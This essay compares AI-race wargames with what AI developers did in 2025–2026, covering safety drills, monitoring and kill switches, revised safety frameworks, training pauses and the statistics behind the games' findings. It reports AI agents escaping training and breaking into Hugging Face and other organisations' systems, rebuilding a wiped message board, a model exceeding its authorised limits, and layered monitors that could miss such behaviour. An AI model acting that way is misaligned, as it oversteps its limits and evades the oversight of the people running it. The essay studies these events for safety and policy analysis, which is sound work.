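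The company also reports that automated monitors flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A drill could measure how often reviewers make this mistake by mixing known bad cases into their ordinary queue and counting how many they approve. It should also include harmless cases, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

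### How quickly could a company stop?

OpenAI has since tested its new monitoring against a recording of the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The test resembles a drill, but OpenAI built the system after studying the incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one.

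An incident in September is better evidence, because nobody knew what the model would do. During training, a model found a way onto the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection had clearly improved since July, although the comparison is not exact because in July OpenAI was dealing with many agents and two companies' networks.

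Several layers of AI screen events before an alert reaches a person. Probes look for suspicious patterns inside the model, other models then review its reasoning and actions, and investigative agents can read the whole record and decide whether a human needs to see it. A mistake at any layer could keep the problem from reaching a human, so a good drill would begin before the alert.

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a way to stop models quickly, which Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*. A central service gives each research job an identity number, and the machines that run the models check with that service whether the job may continue. Once somebody cancels the number, the model can produce no more output for that job. If the service breaks down, it refuses all requests. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the longest delay between a decision to intervene and the end of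 the model's output.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the surrounding research program may keep running but can no longer get anything from the model. OpenAI has published no independent test of the kill switch, and no figures on how often the switch has cancelled jobs or how many cancellations were false alarms.

The published times add up to 18 minutes and 35 seconds: 15 minutes to raise an alert, 3 minutes for a person to open it and 35 seconds to cut off the model. This total leaves out the time people take to decide whether to cut it off. In a clear emergency, such as a model attacking another company's servers, a security engineer might decide in a minute. If the company's best model shows an ambiguous sign of deception, the decision could take weeks, as it does in *AI 2027*, and a faster cutoff wouldn't help.

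### What drills find and what they leave out

In a game, a pause only requires the player to announce it and the facilitator to accept it. A drill can show whether on-call staff recognise the warning and have the authority to act on it, whether the jobs stop, and whether the company knows how to restart.

Small failure rates at each step of a response compound. Suppose, in an invented example, that a response has five steps: the monitor raises an alert, the reviewer takes it seriously, the right executive hears about it, that executive decides in time, and the system stops. If each step works 95 per cent of the time and the steps fail independently, the whole response works only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵), even though every department could truthfully report that its own step is reliable.

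One drill a year would be a poor test of whether a company's emergency response is reliable. A company whose response fails in one emergency out of five has an 80 per cent chance of passing any single drill. If it held a drill every month, its chance of passing all of them in a year would be about 7 per cent. Monthly drills with the chief executive are hardly realistic, but a company could test the earlier steps every month and the whole response less often.

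The published rehearsals mostly cover those earlier steps.

| Rehearsal | What the company promised | What it has published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety drills | At least one a year, as a recommendation in 2023 | No result found |
| OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident | No earlier promise found | An alert about 30 minutes after the escape |
| Anthropic's incident exercises, including a training pause | Exercises promised in the 2025 policy but not in the 2026 versions | No result found |
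| Anthropic's trial affirmative case | A full version once a model reached a set threshold | The finished document |

No published results come from a rehearsal in which a rival was about to overtake the developer. In the usual security exercise, everyone in the company wants the attacker to fail, but a safety pause can divide the company. The games are mainly about that division, which a drill leaves out if it begins with the order to pause.

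Competition can also weaken a company's readiness long before an emergency. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A developer that accepts this overhead has less computing power for research than a rival that doesn't, and executives under pressure could recover some of it by monitoring fewer jobs. A drill held with every monitor switched on won't test whether they would do so.

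### A drill with a rival in it

A more demanding drill could combine the real systems of a safety drill with the competitive pressure of a game. The organisers would choose a promise the company has published, such as pausing if its newest model deceives its testers, and write down before the drill what they think the promise requires. The chief executive or a deputy with real authority would take part, along with the heads of research and safety and whoever was on call. The table shows a possible half-day schedule, with invented times.

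| Time | What happens | What observers record |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Organisers plant a transcript in the live monitoring system, in which a model hides a failed test | Minutes until a person opens the alert |
| 0:45 | Investigators receive a second sign that could be deception or a fault in the test | Who decides whether the promise applies |
| 1:30 | Leaders learn that a fix needs four months and a rival is three months behind | Whether anyone now interprets the promise differently |
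| 2:00 | An official calls and asks the company not to slow down | Who takes the call and what they agree to |
| 3:00 | Leaders sign a decision to stop, continue, or continue with closer monitoring | The decision, the reasons and the conditions for restarting |
| 3:15 | Engineers stop and restart one real, low-priority training job | Time until output ends and the work lost |

The leaders should see the evidence about the model before they hear about the rival. If they agree at 0:45 that the promise applies but say at 1:45 that its wording is unclear, the observers will have learned something the company could never learn from a game with strangers. The observers should also record any compromise in detail, such as the one OpenBrain's chief executive proposes in *AI 2027*.

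The organisers would have to run the drill with several leadership teams to measure the rival's effect, telling half of them that the nearest competitor is a year behind. One company probably doesn't have enough senior people. Suppose it assembled 12 teams, and all six with a distant rival paused but only two of the six with a close rival did. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time if the rival's distance had no effect (two-sided Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.06). Several developers would need to use the same scenario and pool their results.

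Outside observers would make the results more credible, and some may already have access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work on the company's premises with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study AI models and their safety. The arrangements cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication. Such assessors could choose the scenario, watch the leaders decide and publish the timings without revealing security flaws.

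The leaders would still know that no real lead was at stake. An unannounced start would help for the first hour, but the organisers would have to reveal the exercise before anyone acted on a false report about a competitor, since a rumour could reach investors. Stopping a real job would lose a little work, but far less than four months of it. As with executives in a game, a decision to pause would therefore be weaker evidence of what the leaders would really do than a decision to continue.

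Repeating the drill could do harm if it always ended in a compromise, because staff would be practising how to explain away a warning. The company could guard against this by comparing each decision with the interpretation the organisers wrote down at the start, and by either changing the promise openly or changing who has authority to enforce it.

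## Have real developers behaved as the games suggest?

In October 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues published findings from 43 Intelligence Rising games run from 2020 to 2024. They reported what players tended to do, but gave no dates or odds for what real companies would do. The companies' later behaviour can therefore be compared with the players', but it can't confirm or refute the findings as a forecast.

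A resemblance between the games and real companies' behavior is also weaker evidence for the games than it may seem, because players and facilitators had read about AI companies, and the designers based some rules, such as the one for AI talent, on what they saw those companies do. If a real company later acts like a player, the player may have been imitating what the company had already done.

### Promises that depend on rivals

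OpenAI replaced its 2023 safety framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said the new version focuses more sharply on the risks that matter most and has stronger requirements for reducing them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the new version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall risk doesn't increase.

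That proviso leaves a lot to judgement, and OpenAI itself estimates the added risk. Once a rival's unprotected model is available, a second one may add little danger, but small additions can add up. If ten more companies each added a tenth as much risk as the first model created, the total would double, although each could fairly call its own share small.

A company can also end a promise by narrowing what its framework covers. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework set a danger threshold for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025 because, it said, such risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found that reason unconvincing. A closely related risk, harmful manipulation, appears in a separate framework that OpenAI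 wrote to meet specific regulatory obligations. Legal duties may therefore keep a risk in one of a company's frameworks after the company has removed it from its voluntary one.

Anthropic changed its promises more openly, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company could use quicker interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It expected to need these last steps only rarely.

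Even that pledge had an exception, set out in a footnote. Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the American government to regulate.

Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to commit to following those recommendations on its own. An appendix lists the conditions under which the company will still delay, but most of these commitments cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

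If Anthropic had such a model, needed four months to protect it properly, and counted a rival three months behind as close, the two versions would give different answers.

| Nearest rival | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A year behind | Hold the model back until it is protected | Delay for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Three months behind, with weak safeguards | Hold the model back, unless Anthropic uses the footnote to lower its requirements | No promise to delay |
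| Three months behind, with strong safeguards | Hold the model back until it is protected | Delay until Anthropic's protections at least match the rival's |

The games are mainly about the situation in the middle row, where the newer policy contains no promise. The promise in the top row is easier to keep, since even a player who cares only about winning may do better to wait when nobody is likely to catch up. It can also lapse. If the protections took 14 months and Anthropic stopped regarding its lead as significant after nine, it could go ahead before they were finished.

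Later edits probably delayed the point at which a model counts as highly capable. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that the threshold meant a doubling in the pace of overall AI progress, not in its researchers' productivity. In July it added that a model would not qualify if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools, reasoning that a steady trend may continue instead of accelerating. If AI doubled every researcher's output while new ideas became twice as hard to find, progress would stay level and the promises tied to the threshold would not apply.

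Anthropic points out that Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework after Anthropic published its first. Google DeepMind's revisions matter here too, because a change found only at OpenAI and Anthropic might reflect the rivalry between those two companies rather than pressure on every developer.

### Reasons and objections

Anthropic gives several reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the test results were too ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong argument that they are safe, but the results don't prove that they are dangerous. Longer laboratory studies haven't settled the question either, partly because stronger models are available by the time the studies finish. Anthropic also says that the political climate turned against regulation,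 and that it could not provide some of the strongest protections alone. It cites a RAND report in which researchers judged security against the most capable state hackers to be "currently not possible".

In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this had not yet happened. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Holden Karnofsky, one of the originators of such policies, wrote that the old commitments had pressured staff to underplay what models could do. This is a serious objection to strict promises, because an employee who knows that a bad result will stop the company has a reason to find a good one. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Transformer that a company that stopped training while others went ahead would lose its credibility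 to talk about risk.

Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer piece, accepts the logic on its own terms but thinks it would be more accurate for Anthropic to say it "will not" make these commitments alone than that it "cannot". Each word fits part of the policy, because Anthropic can't build defences against a determined state without help or make its rivals stop, but it can stop training its own models. Hashim concludes that voluntary promises won't work if even the developer that seemed most committed to safety won't make them.

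Other critics disagree about how much the old promise was worth. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argues that such policies were always meant to lead to regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. Another replies that the condition that mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea. If so, the rewrite changed the company's likely behaviour less than the new wording suggests, and people who relied on the old text had misjudged it from the start.

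Regulation partly succeeded. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to these frameworks. But the laws that Anthropic describes require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which is a much weaker requirement than having to pause.

Anthropic's rewrite of its promise resembles what company teams did near the end of the game, when they tried to persuade governments to invest in safety so that they wouldn't have to pay for it alone. Anthropic now combines limited promises of its own with advocacy for rules that bind everyone. But players who abandoned a treaty usually did so in secret, while Anthropic published the new text and explained it before the old promise had forced the company to stop. In Intelligence Rising's defection check, players choose only whether to comply or cheat, whereas real companies can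 also amend the promise.

The policy took effect during a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful uses". A source quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* called the timing unrelated. Transformer reports that Amodei refused to lift restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, although the defence secretary had threatened consequences. These could have included invoking the Defense Production Act, which American teams in the games hardly ever used. In the games, American companies often objected to weapons work and then did it in secret in return for favours. By contrast, Anthropic publicly refused, even though this put a $200 million contract at risk.

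### What the companies stopped in 2026

Companies have also kept some promises. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards that its policy required for models able to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It had not established that its model had this ability, but acted as a precaution because it couldn't rule it out. By its own account, the safeguards were feasible at reasonable cost, so keeping the promise did not require the company to fall behind its competitors.

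The stops of 2026 were more disruptive. They followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI attributed to several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, all with weakened refusals for hacking requests. The early signs had not led to a stop. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a UN scientific panel's report, which found that engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. At one point OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents were using and wiped their message board. The agents built a new board within days of evaluations restarting.

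In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing both the break-in and the preliminary evidence about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks. It was also holding back its largest planned training run of this kind, and many Astra and cybersecurity projects remained paused until they met a tougher security standard.

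OpenAI stopped some work because Astra might be rated Critical, before it had proof, whereas OpenBrain's leaders in *AI 2027* hesitate because the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. After a short stop, OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed the model's Critical rating and explained that it required stronger safeguards. Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI was also rewriting the framework in the same month that it was applying it. Constantin reports that one change made the new monitoring mandatory for the company's most capable training runs.

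OpenAI's next stop was broader, covering training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training reached the internet on 20 September. Later that month it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

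Anthropic also stopped some work. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

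By a rough calculation, these stops would use up only a small part of a developer's lead. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days, which is 9 to 27 per cent of the three- to nine-month lead that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain. The actual loss of lead was probably smaller, because other work continued during the August pause and Anthropic was also holding some work back, although the total leaves out the delay to OpenAI's largest run.

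### Pledges, and what followed

In September 2026 several company leaders publicly called for slower AI development. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* urged the industry to slow the improvement of its most advanced systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details needed work. Amodei acknowledged that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limited how far companies in democracies could slow down, and he thought the more ambitious global agreements were unlikely.

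This resembles how companies behaved in the games, urging everyone to take safety seriously while competing hard. But Anthropic promised outside access without waiting for anyone else, whereas company players usually wanted somebody else to pay. The promise is also easier to keep than a pause, because it exposes the company to criticism but doesn't require it to train a smaller model or delay a release.

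Some employees wanted much more. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic shortly before the essay appeared, accusing the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, stayed, but he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a game, either of them might have been one of two or three people running the company, whereas Coxon could resign in protest but had no vote on what Anthropic trained.

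On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes it as voluntary. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but includes no agreement to slow down. Most agreements between players in the games also did not include a slowdown.

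Since October, OpenAI has carried out part of what it promised. On 16 November, about two months after Altman's pledge, it announced that four outside groups were beginning work on its premises. Two days later it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which cites its training pauses and the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of how it sets its pace. It now asks for stronger evidence about a model's behaviour throughout training, in documents called safety cases, and accepts that this slows its releases. Such a standing requirement may reveal more about a company's priorities than a pause after an incident, because it slows releases even when nothing has gone wrong.

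OpenAI has also continued to release dangerous capabilities to limited groups. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, on 5 November it gave a small number of vetted customers a model built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of these were previously unknown. It had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, and planned to widen access to the model within weeks. Intelligence Rising's safety roll doesn't model this kind of limited release, since a team either deploys RTAI or doesn't. Real companies can decide who gets a model and how quickly access grows, which makes it harder to say whether they have delayed a release.

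### Players and companies side by side

The table compares the main patterns from Intelligence Rising with what real developers have done. "Match" means the behaviour is similar, not that it has the same cause.

| In the games | In reality, 2025–2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Companies try not to pay for safety alone | Anthropic tied most of its promises to delay to rivals' progress or protections, and OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements | Match |
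| Most agreements commit teams to less than a slowdown | The White House accord covers controls and auditors | Match |
| Some players pause before anyone reaches RTAI | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training or evaluations | Match |
| Teams rarely give priority to audits of AI laboratories | OpenAI admitted four outside groups, and Anthropic pledged similar access | Mismatch |
| American companies object to weapons work, then often do it for favours | Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms | Mismatch |
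| Companies stress safety to governments but neglect it internally | Both companies left gaps in monitoring, then spent heavily on closing them | Unclear |
| Teams often break agreements to slow down | No slowdown agreement between developers exists to break | Unclear |
| No team delays RTAI over imminent safety concerns | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which is far short of RTAI | Unclear |

The verdicts can't be added up into a score, because the first two rows describe much the same reluctance to act alone, and the mismatch on weapons is based on only one company's refusal in one dispute. The weapons verdict is also the most likely to change. Companies in the games did the weapons work secretly, so a researcher comparing public statements would have recorded them as refusing too.

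The evidence on how companies treat safety internally is mixed. The unmonitored agents at OpenAI look like neglect, but a company that cared a great deal about safety could have made the same mistake honestly. A game's facilitator can see where each team puts its talent, but outsiders can't see how a real company divides its researchers and computing power between safety and faster progress, which would settle the question.

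### Do short pauses test the no-delay finding?

The pauses of 2026 would barely show up in Intelligence Rising, where a turn covers two years. A team that stopped for two weeks and then deployed would do both in one turn, so a facilitator would record that Astra's developer had released it without delay. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, where a round may cover a single month, the same company would seem to hesitate and then go ahead. The real pauses can therefore look like evidence against the games even though part of the difference comes from turn length.

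The stakes were different too. OpenAI could expect to train more models after Astra, and a rival that gained two weeks would not have won a permanent advantage. A team about to deploy RTAI may believe that whoever finishes first controls the future. The 2026 pauses are closer to those that players sometimes made earlier in the game, and they show that stopping early is realistic, at least for a few weeks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had thought these earlier pauses might be less realistic. The pauses that worked in the games left time to verify that the technology was safe, and neither the two-week nor the 11-day pause was long enough to do that for systems much more capable than today's.

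The public break-in also gave OpenAI reasons to pause that had little to do with how it would treat a private warning. The pause is therefore weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a company is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to hold back its most powerful system at the final stage. Suppose also that 95 per cent of willing companies and 80 per cent of unwilling ones would pause for two weeks after their agents broke into another firm. Seeing the pause raises the probability that the company is willing from 50 to only 54 per cent.

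GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test. OpenAI reportedly withheld it because of internal tests, which a company that cared only about speed could have kept quiet about. If 60 per cent of willing companies and 30 per cent of unwilling ones would shelve a model in those circumstances, the probability that OpenAI is willing rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Even so, OpenAI already had the original Astra to sell and was under unusual scrutiny after two incidents in three months. A company can also withhold a model from customers and still rely on it for its own research, which is what makes Agent-4 dangerous in *AI 2027*.

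The written policies resemble the games' final stage more than the pauses do. Anthropic declined in advance to promise a delay when a careless rival is close, which is roughly the situation in which the games' company teams went ahead. In the July 2026 version, however, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy doesn't require it. That leaves the decision to leaders with far more at stake than any player. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. Anthropic's leaders would have to explain a long pause to the investors who financed that growth and would lose money, which players in Intelligence Rising don't have to do.

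A real test would need a company to hold back a system that it believed could put it permanently ahead, because of a private and perhaps ambiguous warning, while a rival was close behind. Outsiders might never hear of such a decision, and would be even less likely to hear of a warning that the company ignored. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how many decisions they changed, and how many they stopped, after somebody inside challenged them. If developers did this, outsiders could compare the 2026 pauses with cases where a similar warning, like the traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May, led to no pause.

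## How much weight do the games' findings deserve?

No real developer has faced the decision that ends these games, so the companies' past behavior can't yet confirm or refute the findings. A finding's credibility depends on how the game produced it and on how well role-play has predicted people's decisions in other fields.

### Four kinds of claim

The weakest claim a game can support is that something could happen, and one session is enough for that. When an AI player refused to build its own successor, the other players learned that a company might face such a refusal, however rare. A stronger claim is that one thing can cause another, for example that fear of a close rival can make a company postpone its safety research. Organisers can support this claim by tracing the steps from the fear to the delay, but the evidence is much better if they also run sessions without that fear.

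Claims about frequency need more support. Organisers can say how often players do something in a game only if they count the occasions on which players could have done it. To say how often real companies would do it, they also need reason to think that company leaders would decide as the players did.

The weight a finding deserves also depends on whether the players determined the result. Players choose whether to sign a treaty, fund safety research or deploy a system, but the facilitator's rulings and dice rolls determine whether a hack succeeds, what a war destroys and whether the system is safe. Findings about players' choices are therefore evidence of how people behave, if only in a game, while findings about consequences mostly reflect the designers' beliefs. For example, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that war never improved a game's ending, but this adds little support for the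 same claim about the real world, because the facilitators ruled on what each conflict destroyed.

The table gives the strongest claim that the public evidence supports for each main finding. None of the findings supports a claim about how often real companies would behave the same way.

| Finding | Strongest claim supported | Obstacle to a stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| No team delays RTAI over imminent safety concerns | Delay is uncommon in this game | Nobody has published the number of chances to delay, and the rules reward deployment |
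| Companies urge others to fund safety and put off their own safety research | Competition can produce this behaviour | Every game had competition, so there is nothing to compare |
| Teams break agreements to slow down | Competition can produce this behaviour | Only a few games had such an agreement |
| Teams steal one another's AI | Common in this game, as the facilitators recall it | The facilitator and the dice decide which thefts succeed |
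| An early pause prevents a catastrophe | It could happen | The rules decide what a pause achieves |
| An AI's refusal to work slows its developer | It could happen | Very few sessions, with a person playing the AI |

Bartels's 2020 dissertation, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, sorts policy games by purpose. System exploration games draw out what experts believe about a problem and how it may develop. Alternative conditions games change the circumstances and compare the resulting decisions. Innovation games look for new options, and evaluation games judge players' actions against a standard.

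As research, Intelligence Rising comes closest to system exploration. Only an alternative conditions game, which compares play under different conditions, can show what causes players to race. The nearest public example is a pair of AI Futures sessions. The American government was the worried one in the first session and the Chinese government in the second, but the AI's goals may have changed too. RAND's notetakers look for new options by listing the plans that officials wished they had. A safety drill that observers score against the company's written promise would be an evaluation.

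### What zero delays can show

Suppose that in each game there is a probability *r* that the deploying team delays for safety. If *n* games are independent, the chance that none of them has a delay is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Statisticians turn this into an upper bound by finding the *r* at which the chance falls to 5 per cent:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 43 games, the upper bound on the rate of delay is 6.7 per cent. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no delays in those games would have been less than 5 per cent.

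But 43 is probably the wrong number. Some games never reached a deployment decision, and the study doesn't report how many did. Several teams often deployed in the same turn, which might raise the number of decisions. If only the 17 games with a completed form counted, the bound would be 16 per cent.

The games also weren't independent, since three people ran them all. A facilitator who makes the offer in a doubtful tone, or late in the evening, may do so every time. The list of games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues published includes four pairs with the same facilitators, type of client and month, and one of these pairs is two conference games in Sweden on consecutive days. Players in such pairs may well have known one another or heard how the earlier game ended.

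A standard correction for this divides the number of games by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of games per facilitator and ρ measures how alike one facilitator's games are, from 0 (no more alike than games run by different facilitators) to 1 (identical). If each game had one facilitator, *m* would be about 14.

| Similarity of one facilitator's games (ρ) | Effective number of games | Upper bound on the rate of delay |
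|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 26 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

The results can't show which row is right, because researchers estimate ρ from how much outcomes differ between facilitators, and here every outcome was the same. A bound of 15 to 26 per cent seems fairer than 7 per cent, but that is a guess.

Even a bound of 26 per cent rules out players in this game usually delaying, but it is consistent with teams never delaying or with one in five doing so. The finding also depends less on accurate memory than most of the others, because the facilitators had made the offer themselves, often to people who cared about AI safety, and would probably have remembered a team that accepted. They might still have misclassified a doubtful case, such as a team that waited partly out of worry and partly to improve its chance of winning.

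The calculation applies only to games with these rules and this kind of player. Another 43 such games without a delay would lower the bound but provide hardly any more evidence about what real companies would do.

### Who produced the evidence

The people who designed Intelligence Rising also ran the sessions, ruled on the players' actions, recalled what had happened and wrote the study. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher acknowledge this, and add that designers who facilitate push the story in particular directions, deliberately and unintentionally. The three also resemble one another in age, gender and academic affiliation, so a belief they all hold could shape every game without any of them noticing.

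The facilitators also received a fixed rate for games with paying clients, though they often waived it. The published list marks 22 of the 43 games as paid, including two of the four for AI companies. The main text divides the 38 games outside conferences into 22 paid and 17 free, which adds up to 39, and the list marks one conference game as paid. This error doesn't affect the findings, but it shows that even the simplest counts in the study are approximate.

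The game's purpose is probably a stronger source of bias than the facilitator's fee, which is fixed and so gives no reason to prefer one ending to another. One of the game's two stated aims is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and a session in which careless companies cause a disaster serves that aim better than one in which everybody behaves sensibly. The charity that has owned the game since 2024 shares the aim, and the research began with a grant from the Long Term Future Fund. This doesn't make the reports false, but researchers with a different outlook would have less reason to remember the disasters.

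The records could settle some of these doubts. The 17 forms contain up to 187 rankings of the games' themes, but the study includes none of them. Facilitators also chose which games to write up, and they may have favored eventful ones.

The choice of teams also limits the findings. Intelligence Rising has no team for OpenAI or Anthropic. The designers chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed that the partnership would last. Start-ups appear only as outside shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that start-ups were building the most innovative AI. A player who represents Alphabet runs a company with other profitable businesses, which could survive a delay more easily than a start-up that sells only AI. Real start-ups might therefore delay even less often than the players did, unless founders who started a company out of concern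 for safety are more willing to accept the loss.

The games had no comparison group. Between 2020 and 2024 the players became better informed about AI risk, many sessions moved from online to in-person play, and ChatGPT made AI a public issue. Nobody can separate the effects of these changes from one another. Nobody can tell what the core rules contributed either, because they stayed broadly the same in all the games.

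Most sessions of other games are unpublished. The AI Futures Project, for example, has run more than 30 exercises, and outsiders know of only a handful. If a striking event happens in 5 per cent of sessions, the chance that it happens at least once in 30 sessions is 79 per cent (1 − 0.95³⁰), and that session is the one people will describe online. Such accounts are good evidence that an event could happen, but they give almost no evidence of how common it is.

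### Has role-play predicted real decisions?

Other researchers have compared role-players' decisions with those made in real conflicts. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six real conflicts, most of them disguised so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Each participant read a description of one character, adopted that role, and then read about the conflict. Groups with one player for each role acted out the conflict until they reached a decision or ran out of time, then matched their decision to one on a list. In a dispute over nurses' pay, for example, groups of five played two managers, two union representatives and a mediator. If the two sides had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, as the employment law of the time required. Eighteen of the 22 groups reached or chose the agreement that the real parties had made.

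Other participants read the same material and judged which decision was most likely. Green also wrote to 558 game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically. Seventy-two of them replied that they were too busy, and 21 sent forecasts. The role-plays were right 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the people using their own judgement 28 per cent. Picking a decision at random would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

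In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) added three conflicts and dropped one. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' own judgement | Game theorists | Student role-plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
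| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers disagree about investing in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and managers dispute pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
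| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-plays did best on all eight conflicts. When Green took the most common role-play result for each conflict, it was right for seven of them. Before seeing any results, 77 academics, managers and others with an interest in conflicts had expected game theorists to do better, guessing that they would be right about half the time and novice role-players 40 per cent of the time.

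The students had nothing to lose by a bad decision, and some received about US$10 for taking part. A game without real losses can therefore predict what people with a great deal at stake will do. That weakens the common objection that players in the AI games have nothing real at stake, though none of the eight conflicts involved stakes like those of an AI race.

Erev and colleagues and Goodwin questioned the choice of conflicts, suggesting that game theorists might do better on some types than on others. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that these concerns did not threaten his conclusion. He then chose the three new conflicts to resemble ones that game theorists had modelled before. Game theorists improved to 39 per cent on these, but the role-plays reached 63 per cent.

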